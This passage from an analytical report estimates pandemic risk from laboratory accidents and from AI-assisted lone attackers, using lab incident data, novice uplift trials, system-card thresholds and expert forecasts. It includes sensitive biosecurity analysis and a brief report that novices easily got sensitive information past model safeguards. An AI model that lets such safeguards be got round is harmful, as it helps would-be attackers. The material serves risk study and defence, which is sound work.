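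| Estimate | Infections per laboratory-year | Chance that one spreads widely | Pandemics per laboratory-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby | 0.2% | 5% to 60% | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 800 |
| Klotz and Sylvester, main case | 0.2% | 1% to 30% | 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 1,700 |
| Gryphon's draft | 0.15% | 0.4% | 1 in 170,000 |
| Fouchier, for his own laboratory | under 0.0001% | under 0.003% | under 1 in 33 billion |

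Apart from Fouchier's, these estimates nearly agree on how often workers get infected and differ mostly on how often an infection spreads. Casagrande, who led the Gryphon study, told Undark that the study's short discussion of absolute risk explains why estimating that risk is a bad idea. Klotz disagreed that the data are too limited to estimate it.

### What the incident lists contain

*High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) lists 71 events involving pathogens that could serve as weapons or that need similar safeguards. Some were deliberate releases, but research accidents are the most common type. The events range from missing samples to the 1979 anthrax leak from a Soviet weapons facility in Sverdlovsk, which killed at least 100 people.

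The dates suggest that such a list depends heavily on who went looking. It has 16 events from 1975 through 2001 and at least 27 from 2002 through 2006, most of them in the United States. American laboratories expanded after the anthrax letters, but campaigners also obtained and published official incident records for 2003 to 2006. Manheim and Lewis regard their total as a lower bound, because workers who fear blame and laboratories that fear losing funds may not report events. An earlier review of the medical literature had found only three of the 71 events.

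According to *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, a 2024 review by Blacksell and colleagues found 309 cases of laboratory-acquired infection or accidental escape from 2000 to 2021, involving 51 pathogens. Eight cases were fatal, and procedural errors by staff accounted for 69.3%. That share supports Lipsitch and Inglesby's doubts about relying on better equipment.

The 309 cases average 14 a year worldwide, which is almost certainly far below the true number. Canada requires laboratories to report incidents, and *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) reports 361 confirmed exposures from 2016 to 2022. Few exposures cause an infection, but *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2023* lists three confirmed infections in one year, and Canada has only about 0.5% of the world's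 population. At least two of the three were caused by common gut bacteria, which are not a pandemic threat.

There is even less evidence about onward spread. US laboratories sent the CDC 639 reports of possible releases between 2004 and 2010. Eleven involved infections, and none of these spread to anyone else, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler et al., 2013). No spread in 11 cases is compatible with a chance as high as 24% that any given infection spreads. These cases are also weak evidence about influenza, because none of the 11 infections was viral.

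SARS is a better comparison. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* describes six documented escapes of the virus after the 2003 epidemic, one each in Singapore and Taipei and four from a single laboratory in Beijing. The student infected in Singapore was working with a different virus and didn't know that SARS had contaminated the samples. None of his 84 known contacts fell ill. The Beijing infections did spread, to six or eleven people outside the laboratory, depending on the source, and killed a researcher's mother. Health authorities contained that outbreak, but SARS is much easier to stop than influenza because patients seldom infect others before they have symptoms. Four escapes from one laboratory suggest that accidents are not independent.

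One mistake can reach thousands of laboratories at once. Manheim and Lewis list an incident in 2004 and 2005 in which a supplier sent diagnostic test kits containing H2N2 influenza, the cause of the 1957 pandemic, to about 6,500 laboratories around the world. No one is known to have been infected. In a case like this, having more laboratories means that one supplier's error exposes more people, but it has little effect on how often such errors happen.

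### The 1977 influenza pandemic

The only pandemic that many researchers attribute to laboratory work began in 1977, when an H1N1 influenza virus that had circulated in the 1950s reappeared and infected millions of people. Influenza viruses mutate constantly, so the 1977 virus's close match to a strain from the 1950s suggests that someone had kept it frozen.

Researchers disagree about how the 1977 pandemic virus got out. *Biosafety and Biosecurity* lists a laboratory accident and an escape from a vaccine trial as the leading hypotheses. Klotz and Sylvester count the pandemic as a laboratory escape, and Manheim and Lewis list it as an accident in a program of unclear type. Fouchier replied that nobody can conclude the virus came from a modern high-containment laboratory, because scientists in 1977 worked with limited containment and tested both weakened and ordinary strains on people.

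Whether a vaccine trial caused the pandemic affects which exposure to count. A trial can give a live virus to hundreds of volunteers who then go home, so its risk depends on the number of volunteers and how well the virus has been weakened. If a trial was the cause, the pandemic doesn't belong in a rate per laboratory-year.

Even if the 1977 influenza pandemic was a laboratory accident, one such pandemic from 1977 onward is compatible with any rate between about one every nine years and one every 1,900 years. Uncertainty about the origin of covid-19 makes the rate even harder to estimate. *Biosafety and Biosecurity* cites a 2024 study in which most experts thought a natural origin likely, but about a fifth gave some other origin a probability above 50%.

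### How many laboratories there are

In 2023, King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023* counted 69 level 4 laboratories in operation, under construction or planned, up from 59 in 2021 (King's College London, *Boom in labs handling dangerous pathogens*, 2023). Of the 69, 51 were operating, including 24 in Europe, 12 in North America and nine in Asia (Dark Daily, *Of 27 BSL-4 labs assessed, Global Biolabs ranked only seven*). Eleven of the other 18 were in Asia. The report also found that about three-quarters of the operating laboratories are in cities.

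The growth rate is less clear. The Japan Times (2023) put the total at 25 about a decade earlier, while Merler and colleagues cite 38 in 2010 and 2011. By these figures, the number of operating laboratories has either doubled in about ten years or grown by a third.

Much of this dispute concerns level 3 laboratories rather than level 4, because the contested influenza experiments took place at level 3. CSET's *Mapping Biosafety Level 3 Laboratories by Publications* notes that no comprehensive list of level 3 laboratories exists. The United States alone had 1,362 in 2008. The 0.2% rate is based on 2,044 laboratory-years that include levels 2 and 4, because separate figures for level 3 were not public. The true rate for level 3 must be higher, by an unknown amount.

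A laboratory-year is a crude unit because some laboratories have three workers and others fifty. Lipsitch and Inglesby also used records from a US infectious disease institute, which had three infections in 634,500 hours of level 3 work, or about 1% per full-time worker per year. At that rate, a laboratory with five full-time workers would have an infection about every 20 years, compared with every 500 years at the rate of 0.2% per laboratory-year.

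### Doubling the number of laboratories

Suppose that 50 laboratories work with contagious viruses, each has a 0.2% chance of an accidental infection per year, and 5% of infections cause a pandemic. The table shows what happens if the number of laboratories doubles:

| Scenario | Infections per year | Average time between pandemics | Chance of a pandemic within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 laboratories | 0.10 | 200 years | 22% |
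| 100, same accident rate | 0.20 | 100 years | 39% |
| 100, new ones twice as accident-prone | 0.30 | 67 years | 53% |
| 100, same rate at first, then learning halves it everywhere | 0.10 | 200 years | 22% |
| 100, new ones twice as accident-prone, then all rates halve | 0.15 | 133 years | 31% |

Doubling the number of laboratories can therefore triple the risk or leave it unchanged, depending on how the accident rate changes. The third row may describe some of the current growth, because King's College London found that many of the Asian countries adding laboratories fastest score poorly on managing biological risks.

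Growth can also delay the benefit of learning. If the number of laboratories doubles every ten years and none closes, half of them are always less than ten years old. If laboratories have twice the normal accident rate in their first ten years, the average rate stays 50% above normal as long as the growth continues.

We can't tell from the record which row is closest to the truth. Manheim and Lewis found no clear trend in two surveys of laboratory infections, one covering 1979 to 2004 and the other extending it to 2015. If the number of laboratories grew over that period, as it did at level 4, the rate per laboratory may have fallen, or laboratories may have reported a smaller share of their infections. The proportional model is a reasonable default for accidents, but nobody has confirmed it with data.

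### Accident rates and deliberate release

Accident rates are weak evidence of how often someone would release a pathogen on purpose. Better gloves and training prevent spills but don't affect motive, and an insider who wants to cause an outbreak will avoid treatment and quarantine. The risk from insiders also depends more on how many people have access than on how many laboratories there are.

The risks from accidents and from deliberate release by insiders can still be compared. If each laboratory has a 0.2% chance of an infection each year, and each infection has a 5% chance of spreading, accidents cause one pandemic per 10,000 laboratory-years. The US records cover about 34 people with access per laboratory, so that is one pandemic per 340,000 person-years. Assuming every deliberate release causes a pandemic, insiders would add the same risk if about 3 per million of them made an attempt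 each year. At Righetti's central guess for skilled biology PhDs, 0.3 per million, deliberate release would cause a tenth as many pandemics as accidents. At the top of his range, the two would cause about the same number.

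## Experiments and measurements on how AI spreads capability

So far, the capable actors counted in N have mostly been people with training, such as scientists, engineers and laboratory staff. AI might add people who have none. It makes someone a capable actor only if it lets them finish a real task that was beyond them before. Estimates of how fast this is happening often don't separate finishing such a task from gaining access to a strong model or answering technical questions better with its help.

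Suppose M people have a suitable model, the equipment and the time to try, and the model raises the share who would finish from p₀ to p₁. Then

newly capable actors = M × (p₁ − p₀)

A free download can raise M overnight. The difference p₁ − p₀ is much harder to measure, because someone has to watch people do the work.

### Better answers

AI improves novices' answers to difficult biology problems. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little or no biology experience problems to solve on a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Some had only the internet, and others could also use leading models from mid-2025. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they outscored experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. Despite the models'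 safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information.

The blog post *Novice Uplift?* gives the accuracy behind this ratio as about 5% for novices without AI and 17% with it, so even the assisted novices got most answers wrong. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with AI, which suggests that the novices weren't using the models well.

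### A trial in a working laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such answers help novices complete laboratory work. The nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory from June to August 2025, with safety training but no technical instruction. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

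The main outcome was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together, these tasks are a proxy for building a virus from a known genetic sequence.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| 95% interval for that rate | 2% to 13% | 3% to 14% |
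| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| The same, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

AI made no detectable difference to the main outcome, but it seemed to help people get further. The researchers divided the work into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. The AI group also finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

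These secondary results are only suggestive, because the researchers chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished. Getting further also doesn't guarantee finishing, although someone who made early progress might finish with more than eight weeks.

### What the null result rules out

The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. So the data are compatible with AI cutting the rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6, but a fivefold rise is well outside the interval. In terms of N, the trial's counts imply that giving AI to 1,000 people in the same conditions would result in between 100 fewer and 70 more of them finishing.

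The interval is wide because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that at the rates they got, one or two lucky participants can swing the result. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have come out ahead. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. By the usual formula, they would have needed about 350 people per group to detect a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% with the 90% reliability they had aimed for.

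The trial also differs from a real attempt in ways that could make its results too high or too low. Participants were given a laboratory and materials, some of their tasks were simplified, and they never had to combine the steps into one project. The 6.6% figure therefore does not estimate how many novices could make a dangerous virus. But a determined person could take longer than the trial's eight weeks, and someone with scientific training would be better at spotting a model's mistakes.

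Righetti, a senior author of the trial, had estimated an elevenfold rise in the number of capable people. The result doesn't contradict that estimate, because he was modeling a future AI system.

### Bad advice or clumsy hands

Novices may have failed to turn better answers into finished work because they lacked hands-on laboratory practice or because the models gave them bad advice. Better models should help if the problem was bad advice, but might not help much if it was lack of practice.

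Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the AI group's conversations and notebooks for the DNA-assembly task. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having requested the right ones. But many had requested several options and then used the wrong one. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 used the wrong components and four more used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 (41%) did.

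If all 60 had started correctly and succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who made the right choices may also have been more careful at the bench. Still, much of the failure happened before the work required manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

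*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) warns biosecurity planners against relying on inexperience to stop attackers. The trial gives this warning some support. More than half of the internet-only group completed the cell-growing task, which the trial's designers had expected to be hard for anyone without a mentor. Practical demonstration still mattered, since both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

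### What forecasters expected

Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report the median forecasts of the share who would complete all three core tasks. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions:

| Forecasters | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
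|---|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The superforecasters came closest and the virologists were furthest off, though the groups were so small that the differences could be due to chance. The virologists mainly overestimated how many novices could do the work at all. They expected the smallest proportional gain from AI, a ratio of 1.3, which is close to the trial's pooled estimate. An expert can therefore judge roughly how much a tool changes the number of capable people even when their estimate of that number is badly wrong.

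After learning the result, the forecasters predicted that 7% of the AI group would succeed if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% if someone repeated it in 2030. The 2030 figure is less than half what they had first predicted for 2025, and it looks low if the newer models really have stopped giving much of the bad advice.

Checking such forecasts is slow and expensive. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, reports that the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. If costs rose in proportion, a trial with 350 people per group would cost almost $9 million. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a comparable hacking trial, which ran with 157 participants from September 2025 to January 2026. Developers have since replaced the models tested in both trials with much stronger ones.

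### How developers judged their 2026 models

Without newer laboratory trials, the best evidence on current models comes from the system cards that developers publish when they release a model. OpenAI's "High" level for biology means that a model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. As a precaution, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in 2025, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model met this definition. In 2026 it treated all three of its GPT-5.6 models as High.

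OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, uses firmer wording. OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol "meet" the High threshold for biology and chemistry, according to a passage quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The company placed both models at the more serious Critical level for cybersecurity but not for biology.

Anthropic defined its thresholds differently but reached a similar position. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as reaching its lower biological threshold, which concerns weapons that already exist. In November, according to the review *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons.

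Outside testers found that GPT-6.2 Astra had extensive biological knowledge but did not show a sudden jump in capability. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), a version of the model without its biological filters scored about 61% on a test of practical virology, compared with 21.6% for experts. Results on other tests were mixed, and some were lower than those of earlier models. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes two pandemic experts who found the model weak at coming up with new kinds of threat.

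None of these judgments gives a value for p₁ − p₀, because a threshold sorts models into levels and the knowledge tests score answers. OpenAI also included an exercise closer to real work, in which the model ran several weeks of simulated laboratory experiments on harmless organisms. But according to the system card, the company has not yet decided what result would be concerning.

### How cheaper computing spreads a capability

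Once one company has a capability, others usually follow. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain this with a simple model. Money buys computing operations at a rate set by hardware prices, f_h. Algorithms turn those operations into performance at a rate f_a. So

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

Both functions improve over time. This makes a given level of performance cheaper, so more actors can afford it (the access effect). It also means a given budget buys more performance, so the biggest spenders keep moving ahead and usually discover new capabilities first (the performance effect).

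Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that a dollar buys twice as much computing power about every two years, and that better algorithms halved the computing needed for one image-recognition task every nine months. Together, these trends cut the cost of a given capability by a factor of about 3.6 each year. This roughly matches the only price history they give, in which training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

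At that rate, an actor with a tenth of the leader's budget reaches the same capability 1.8 years later:

| Training budget | Years behind an actor who spends $1 billion |
|---|---|
| $100 million | 1.8 |
| $10 million | 3.6 |
| $1 million | 5.4 |

By the time an actor spending $100 million can match what the leader's $1 billion bought at the start, the leader's $1 billion buys what would originally have cost $10 billion. The delays would be longer if leaders kept their algorithms secret, because hardware improvements alone take 6.6 years to cut costs tenfold. Costs may also fall at a different rate for language models than for image recognition.

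A leading company can remove the delay by publishing its model's parameters, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who downloads them avoids the training cost, and nobody can recall the copies. The number of people with access then depends on whether a few companies publish theirs, as well as on the price of computing.

### The lag between closed and downloadable models

The delay is now much shorter than the table suggests. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from general benchmark scores that on December 3 the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American downloadable model was about six months behind. For cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), published in October, reports a gap of six to seven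 months.

These figures measure the lag from the date a closed model goes on sale. Companies have stronger models that they haven't released, or that they share only with selected defenders, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The time between when a capability first appears and when anyone can download it for free can therefore be longer than the published lag.

Keeping a model closed may not stop others from gaining its capabilities. *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a test of whether AI agents can recreate specialized biology software from limited public information. When SecureBio ran this test on GPT-6.2 Astra, the model's versions exceeded the published baselines in some cases. If agents become reliable at this, withholding a tool but publishing its method will delay others less.

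A lag in benchmark scores mainly measures when a given quality of answer becomes available without restrictions, though it is sometimes taken to measure how quickly the number of dangerous people grows. Suppose that 100,000 people (M) have the equipment and time to attempt some task, and that a model raises the share who would finish from 5% (p₀) to 7% (p₁). The model adds 2,000 capable people, most of whom would never want to cause harm, and this number is the same whether the model becomes downloadable after three months or after seven. The lag determines when the number of capable people (N) rises, while the size of the rise depends on M and p₁ − p₀.

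Small differences in score can also matter a lot or very little. If skill follows a bell curve, as in the earlier example, a small drop in difficulty can make a task possible for many more people at one point on the curve than at another. A model that is three months behind on average may already be good enough for a particular task, or it may still give a piece of wrong advice that stops most novices.

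### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner calls the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During this time, governments and companies know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

Toner's argument rests on the access effect. A policy aimed at the most advanced systems can focus on a few very large computing clusters, because reaching the frontier always takes enormous resources. Preventing misuse, however, means restricting a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice make a pathogen, and the cost of reaching that level keeps falling. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch everyone who owns a large plot of land because its soil contains traces of uranium. Controls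 kept in place indefinitely would become steadily more invasive and less effective.

She would instead use the buffer to strengthen defenses, for instance by helping power and water companies secure their networks, screening orders for sensitive biological materials, and stockpiling protective equipment. She also favors lengthening the buffer through better forecasts and modest delays in releasing models. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) likewise recommends adaptation alongside restrictions on what AI systems can do.

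In the four-factor formula, a six-month delay by itself only postpones the rise in N. If defenders complete a defense within those six months, they also lower s or H in every later year.

Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short. Three to seven months might be enough for a well-run software company to fix its own products, but it is far too short to develop and distribute a new vaccine. Pilz and colleagues add that some fields, such as biotechnology, may favor attackers so heavily that defenders can't protect against them well even with superior models. In that case, the argument for strict controls is stronger, because restricting access could be the only measure that works in time, even if it works for only a few years. The buffer can also disappear without warning if somebody finds a technique that makes already downloaded models much more capable.

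It's also hard to tell when a buffer begins. Toner thought the buffer for helping novices make known pathogens had already begun, partly because OpenAI had described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningful help. But Hong and colleagues detected no effect of mid-2025 models on completed work. Knowledge tests give early warnings but can exaggerate what people will manage to do. Laboratory trials are more realistic, but if one takes a year and downloadable models follow within months, the buffer will end before the results arrive. This favors defenses that help whichever model comes next, such as disease monitoring and stocks of protective equipment, because governments can start on them without waiting for a trial.

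## Expert forecasts and risk models for biological attacks

Even a perfect laboratory trial would show only how many people can complete a task. Estimating yearly risk also requires estimates of how many of those people would attack, how often an attack would work and how many people it would kill. Righetti made these estimates step by step for lone attackers, defined as one to five people acting without direction from a state or terrorist organization. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to estimate the overall risk directly.

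### From graduates to expected deaths

Righetti's model starts with everyone who has a given level of education and enough money to equip themselves. To estimate the number of capable actors, it multiplies this pool by the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, then by the share of those who could also handle the practical side, such as working without detection. The model then multiplies the result by the yearly attempt rate, the chance that an attack starts an epidemic (more than 10,000 deaths within three years), and the number of deaths if it does.

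For science and engineering graduates, for example, he gets the first number by starting with the roughly 435,000 Americans who earn a bachelor's degree in these fields each year. He multiplies by 25 for the graduating classes still of working age, by 0.6 for the share with enough money, and by 3.5 to include the rest of the world. The result is about 23 million people, which he rounds to 20 million.

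He guessed that 1% of them could do the laboratory work. He had no direct measurements, and the experts he interviewed disagreed strongly. Some thought even someone with a biology PhD would struggle outside their specialty, while others thought most novices could learn from online courses.

Persistence matters here as much as skill. He assumes that about half of would-be attackers give up each time the required effort doubles, so four times as many would persist for three months as for a year. Experts' answers implied that 63% of graduates' successes would come from people who keep trying for at least a year. A tool would add little risk if it helped only these few determined people, but it could add a lot if it cut a year's work to three months.

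With his central values, the calculation for a world without AI coaching is:

| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could do the laboratory work | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Could also handle the practical side | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Capable people | 20,000 | 52,000 | 52,000 |
| Attempts per million capable people per year | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
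| Attempts per year | 0.0060 | 0.0016 | 0.0005 |

(His summary tables label the third row as the share caught or stopped, but his calculation uses it as the share who succeed.)

The total is about one attempt every 120 years. He gives each attempt a 20% chance of starting an epidemic, so the yearly chance of an epidemic is 0.16%. His published figures are 0.15% and 89,000 capable people, rather than 0.16% and 124,000, because he ran simulations that draw each input from a range.

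In the AI scenario, 11% of graduates in a trial can synthesize a pathogen as complex as influenza when they use AI, compared with 1% without it. AI also helps people write attack plans that a panel of judges rates as satisfactory. Righetti assumes that such a system would double the PhDs' laboratory success, raise everyone else's tenfold, and double the attempt rate of people without PhDs. The yearly chance of an epidemic then rises from 0.15% to about 1.0%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. He values the increase at about $100 billion a year.

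Dividing 12,000 deaths by the added 0.85 percentage points gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, but his table of inputs gives 2.5 million. The gap is probably because the published results are medians. His range for deaths is 100,000 to 10 million. If the distribution is log-normal, the median is 1 million and the mean is about 2.7 million.

This also matters for the headline estimate, because rare but enormous epidemics raise expected harm far above the median. If his ranges for yearly deaths are also roughly log-normal, the averages are about four times his published figures, or 8,000 deaths a year without AI coaching and 58,000 with it.

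### Changing one input at a time

Starting from the 0.16% in the table's calculation, single changes have these effects:

| Change | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| None | 0.16% |
| Twice as many people in every group | 0.32% |
| Twice as many science graduates only | 0.19% |
| Graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| PhDs' attempt rate rises tenfold | 1.2% |
| PhDs' attempt rate falls tenfold | 0.05% |

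In the model, risk changes in proportion to any change that affects everyone equally. Doubling the number of graduates has little effect because they account for only a fifth of the initial risk. The last two rows cover Righetti's range of uncertainty about PhDs' willingness, and they change the estimated risk more than a tenfold improvement in what graduates can do.

Willingness matters even more once AI has spread the capability. The next table keeps the AI scenario's 1.1 million capable people and changes only the attempt rate of those without PhDs:

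| Attempts per million per year, people without PhDs | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| None | 0.24% |
| 0.001 | 0.26% |
| 0.03 for graduates, 0.01 for others (unchanged) | 0.7% |
| 0.06 for graduates, 0.02 for others (his scenario) | 1.1% |
| 0.3, the same as PhDs | 6.6% |

The same number of capable people can mean a 0.24% risk or a 6.6% risk. The second row uses the rate from an appendix to the study, which concludes that a given person has about a one-in-a-billion (0.001 per million) chance per year of seriously pursuing such an attack. The main text uses a rate 30 times higher for graduates. With the appendix's rate, AI coaching would roughly double the risk, from 0.12% to 0.26%, instead of multiplying it by seven.

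These rates are based on little historical evidence. Righetti looked for past attackers who might have tried to start an epidemic if they had been able to. He counted about two comparable science graduates in 30 years, and converted this to 0.01 attempts per million person-years. He also estimated the rate of plots to assassinate US presidents at about 0.1 per million. He chose a value between the two.

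The comparison with assassins is doubtful. It divides 32 plots since the Second World War by 400 million person-years, but American adults have lived more than 8 billion person-years in that time. Dividing by that total would make the rate at least 20 times lower.

If the rate of 0.03 per million a year applied to all 20 million graduates, about 18 of them would have made a serious effort in 30 years, but the record shows only two. Righetti says public databases probably miss many attempts. That's plausible, since he expects most people to give up within a few months, but it also means the record can't be used to confirm his rate or rule it out.

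The practical success rate is also uncertain. He writes that he raised the rate for novices to 50% because people who master the laboratory work are probably more competent than average, but his tables use 26% or 33%. At 50%, the yearly chance in the AI scenario would be about 1.9%.

Righetti also considers an AI system that helps attackers identify more dangerous viruses. The number of capable people stays at 981,000, as in his published AI scenario, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000 a year, mostly because each epidemic kills more people.

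### Whether the reviewers were independent

Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. The median expert thought AI coaching would raise the number of capable people from 75,000 to 350,000 and the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.2% to 0.6%. Like Righetti, the median expert expected risk to grow more slowly than N.

This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the reviewers had read a draft with his reasoning before they answered. People tend to stay near a number they have already seen, an effect called anchoring. He acknowledges the trade-off and points to the Forecasting Research Institute's larger survey, whose participants had not seen his estimates. But the two projects overlap, because he used some of the survey's answers to set some of his inputs, and the institute recommended the five superforecasters because they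 had given good answers in the survey. He didn't, however, know the survey's median for the overall risk when he made his own estimate.

Even with anchoring, some reviewers' 90% ranges for the same input did not overlap. Three reviewers thought that raising the attempt rate in the AI scenario was too speculative, while another expected attempts to increase in every group, perhaps most among science graduates. One doubted that AI would solve a lone attacker's technical problems at all.

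### The Forecasting Research Institute's survey

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They answered between December 2024 and February 2025, according to a news story carried by Wish Pittsburgh. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028.

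Participants then considered 13 possible advances in AI. The median expert's forecast rose to 1.5% on the assumption that AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments. Several other advances raised the forecast by similar amounts.

The superforecasters gave similar answers. The two groups had been much further apart in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that superforecasters gave a 1.5% chance, and domain experts an 8% chance, that a genetically engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity by 2050. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* explains that the organizers didn't ask for written reasons for forecasts about the worst biological catastrophes, because those reasons could be dangerous.

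The experts' forecasts for the years up to 2030 imply a 0.18% annual chance of an event that kills at least 80 million people. The later survey's experts gave only 0.3% for a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, a threshold 800 times lower. If both were right, more than half of such epidemics would kill at least 80 million people, which is hard to believe. The choice of experts evidently affects the estimates a great deal.

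### Comparing the two estimates

The increase from 0.15% to 1.05% in the model looks much like the increase from 0.3% to 1.5% in the survey, but they refer to different events:

| | Righetti | Forecasting Research Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Who causes the epidemic | One to five people acting alone | Anyone, including states |
| Laboratory accidents | Excluded | Included |
| Minimum deaths | 10,000 | 100,000 |
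| What AI has achieved | More graduates complete the work, with planning help | AI matches top virologists on a test |

The survey covers more causes than Righetti's estimate, which should raise its percentage, but it also requires more deaths, which should lower it. The higher death threshold may not matter much, because nearly all of Righetti's range for deaths lies above 100,000. He thinks the survey's baseline is twice his partly because it includes accidents.

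Comparing ratios can mislead when the baselines differ. AI coaching for novices would do little to change the risk from states or careless laboratories, so including those sources in the baseline makes the same added risk look like a smaller multiple. It is fairer to compare the added risk itself, which is 0.9 percentage points a year in the model and 1.2 in the survey. These figures are close, given that both ranges span at least a factor of ten.

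Both percentages are yearly risks for the whole world. Per capable person, Righetti's estimate falls from 1.7 in 100 million to 1.1 in 100 million with AI. The survey's headline forecasts don't include an estimate of N, so they can't be converted to a risk per person.

### From a test score to a capable person

By April 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute and the testing organization SecureBio had found that OpenAI's o3 model matched the top team of virologists. Most participants in the survey, which had closed two months earlier, thought AI would not reach this milestone until after 2030.

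Taken literally, this meant that the median expert should now expect a 1.5% yearly risk. But the experts' answers to another question suggest that they had not settled on how much a test score matters. Their median forecast was lower, at 1.25%, when they assumed that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to synthesize influenza, even though that would be far more alarming than a good test result. Perhaps they took the test result as a sign that AI would be powerful in other ways too.

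*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) objects that research on AI and biological risk is still early and speculative, and that knowledge is only one part of what an attack requires. This objection applies fully to forecasts that depend on a test score. It applies less to Righetti's model, which defines its laboratory threshold by what people complete in a trial and treats practical obstacles separately. Righetti addresses the dispute over tacit knowledge, the skill people gain only by practice, by making it an explicit input that such trials can measure.

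The first trial of this kind found no detectable benefit from mid-2025 models. Before and after forecasters learned this result, Parry and colleagues asked them how likely a human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage was in 2028. The median forecast before the result was 0.3%, even though AI had by then passed the virology test and the event was broader than in the first survey. This was a different panel, so the lower figure doesn't show that the original experts changed their minds, but it does show that a 1.5% risk had not become the common view.

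After the result, the median fell to 0.2%. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their forecasts, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The 15 who had predicted the trial most accurately started lower, at 0.18%, and fell to 0.10%. The first forecasts varied widely, with the middle half running from 0.005% to 1%. The spread narrowed considerably in the second round, but participants had also seen each other's forecasts by then, so some of the agreement may be conformity.

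Parry and colleagues also asked what a future trial would imply if more people succeeded with AI:

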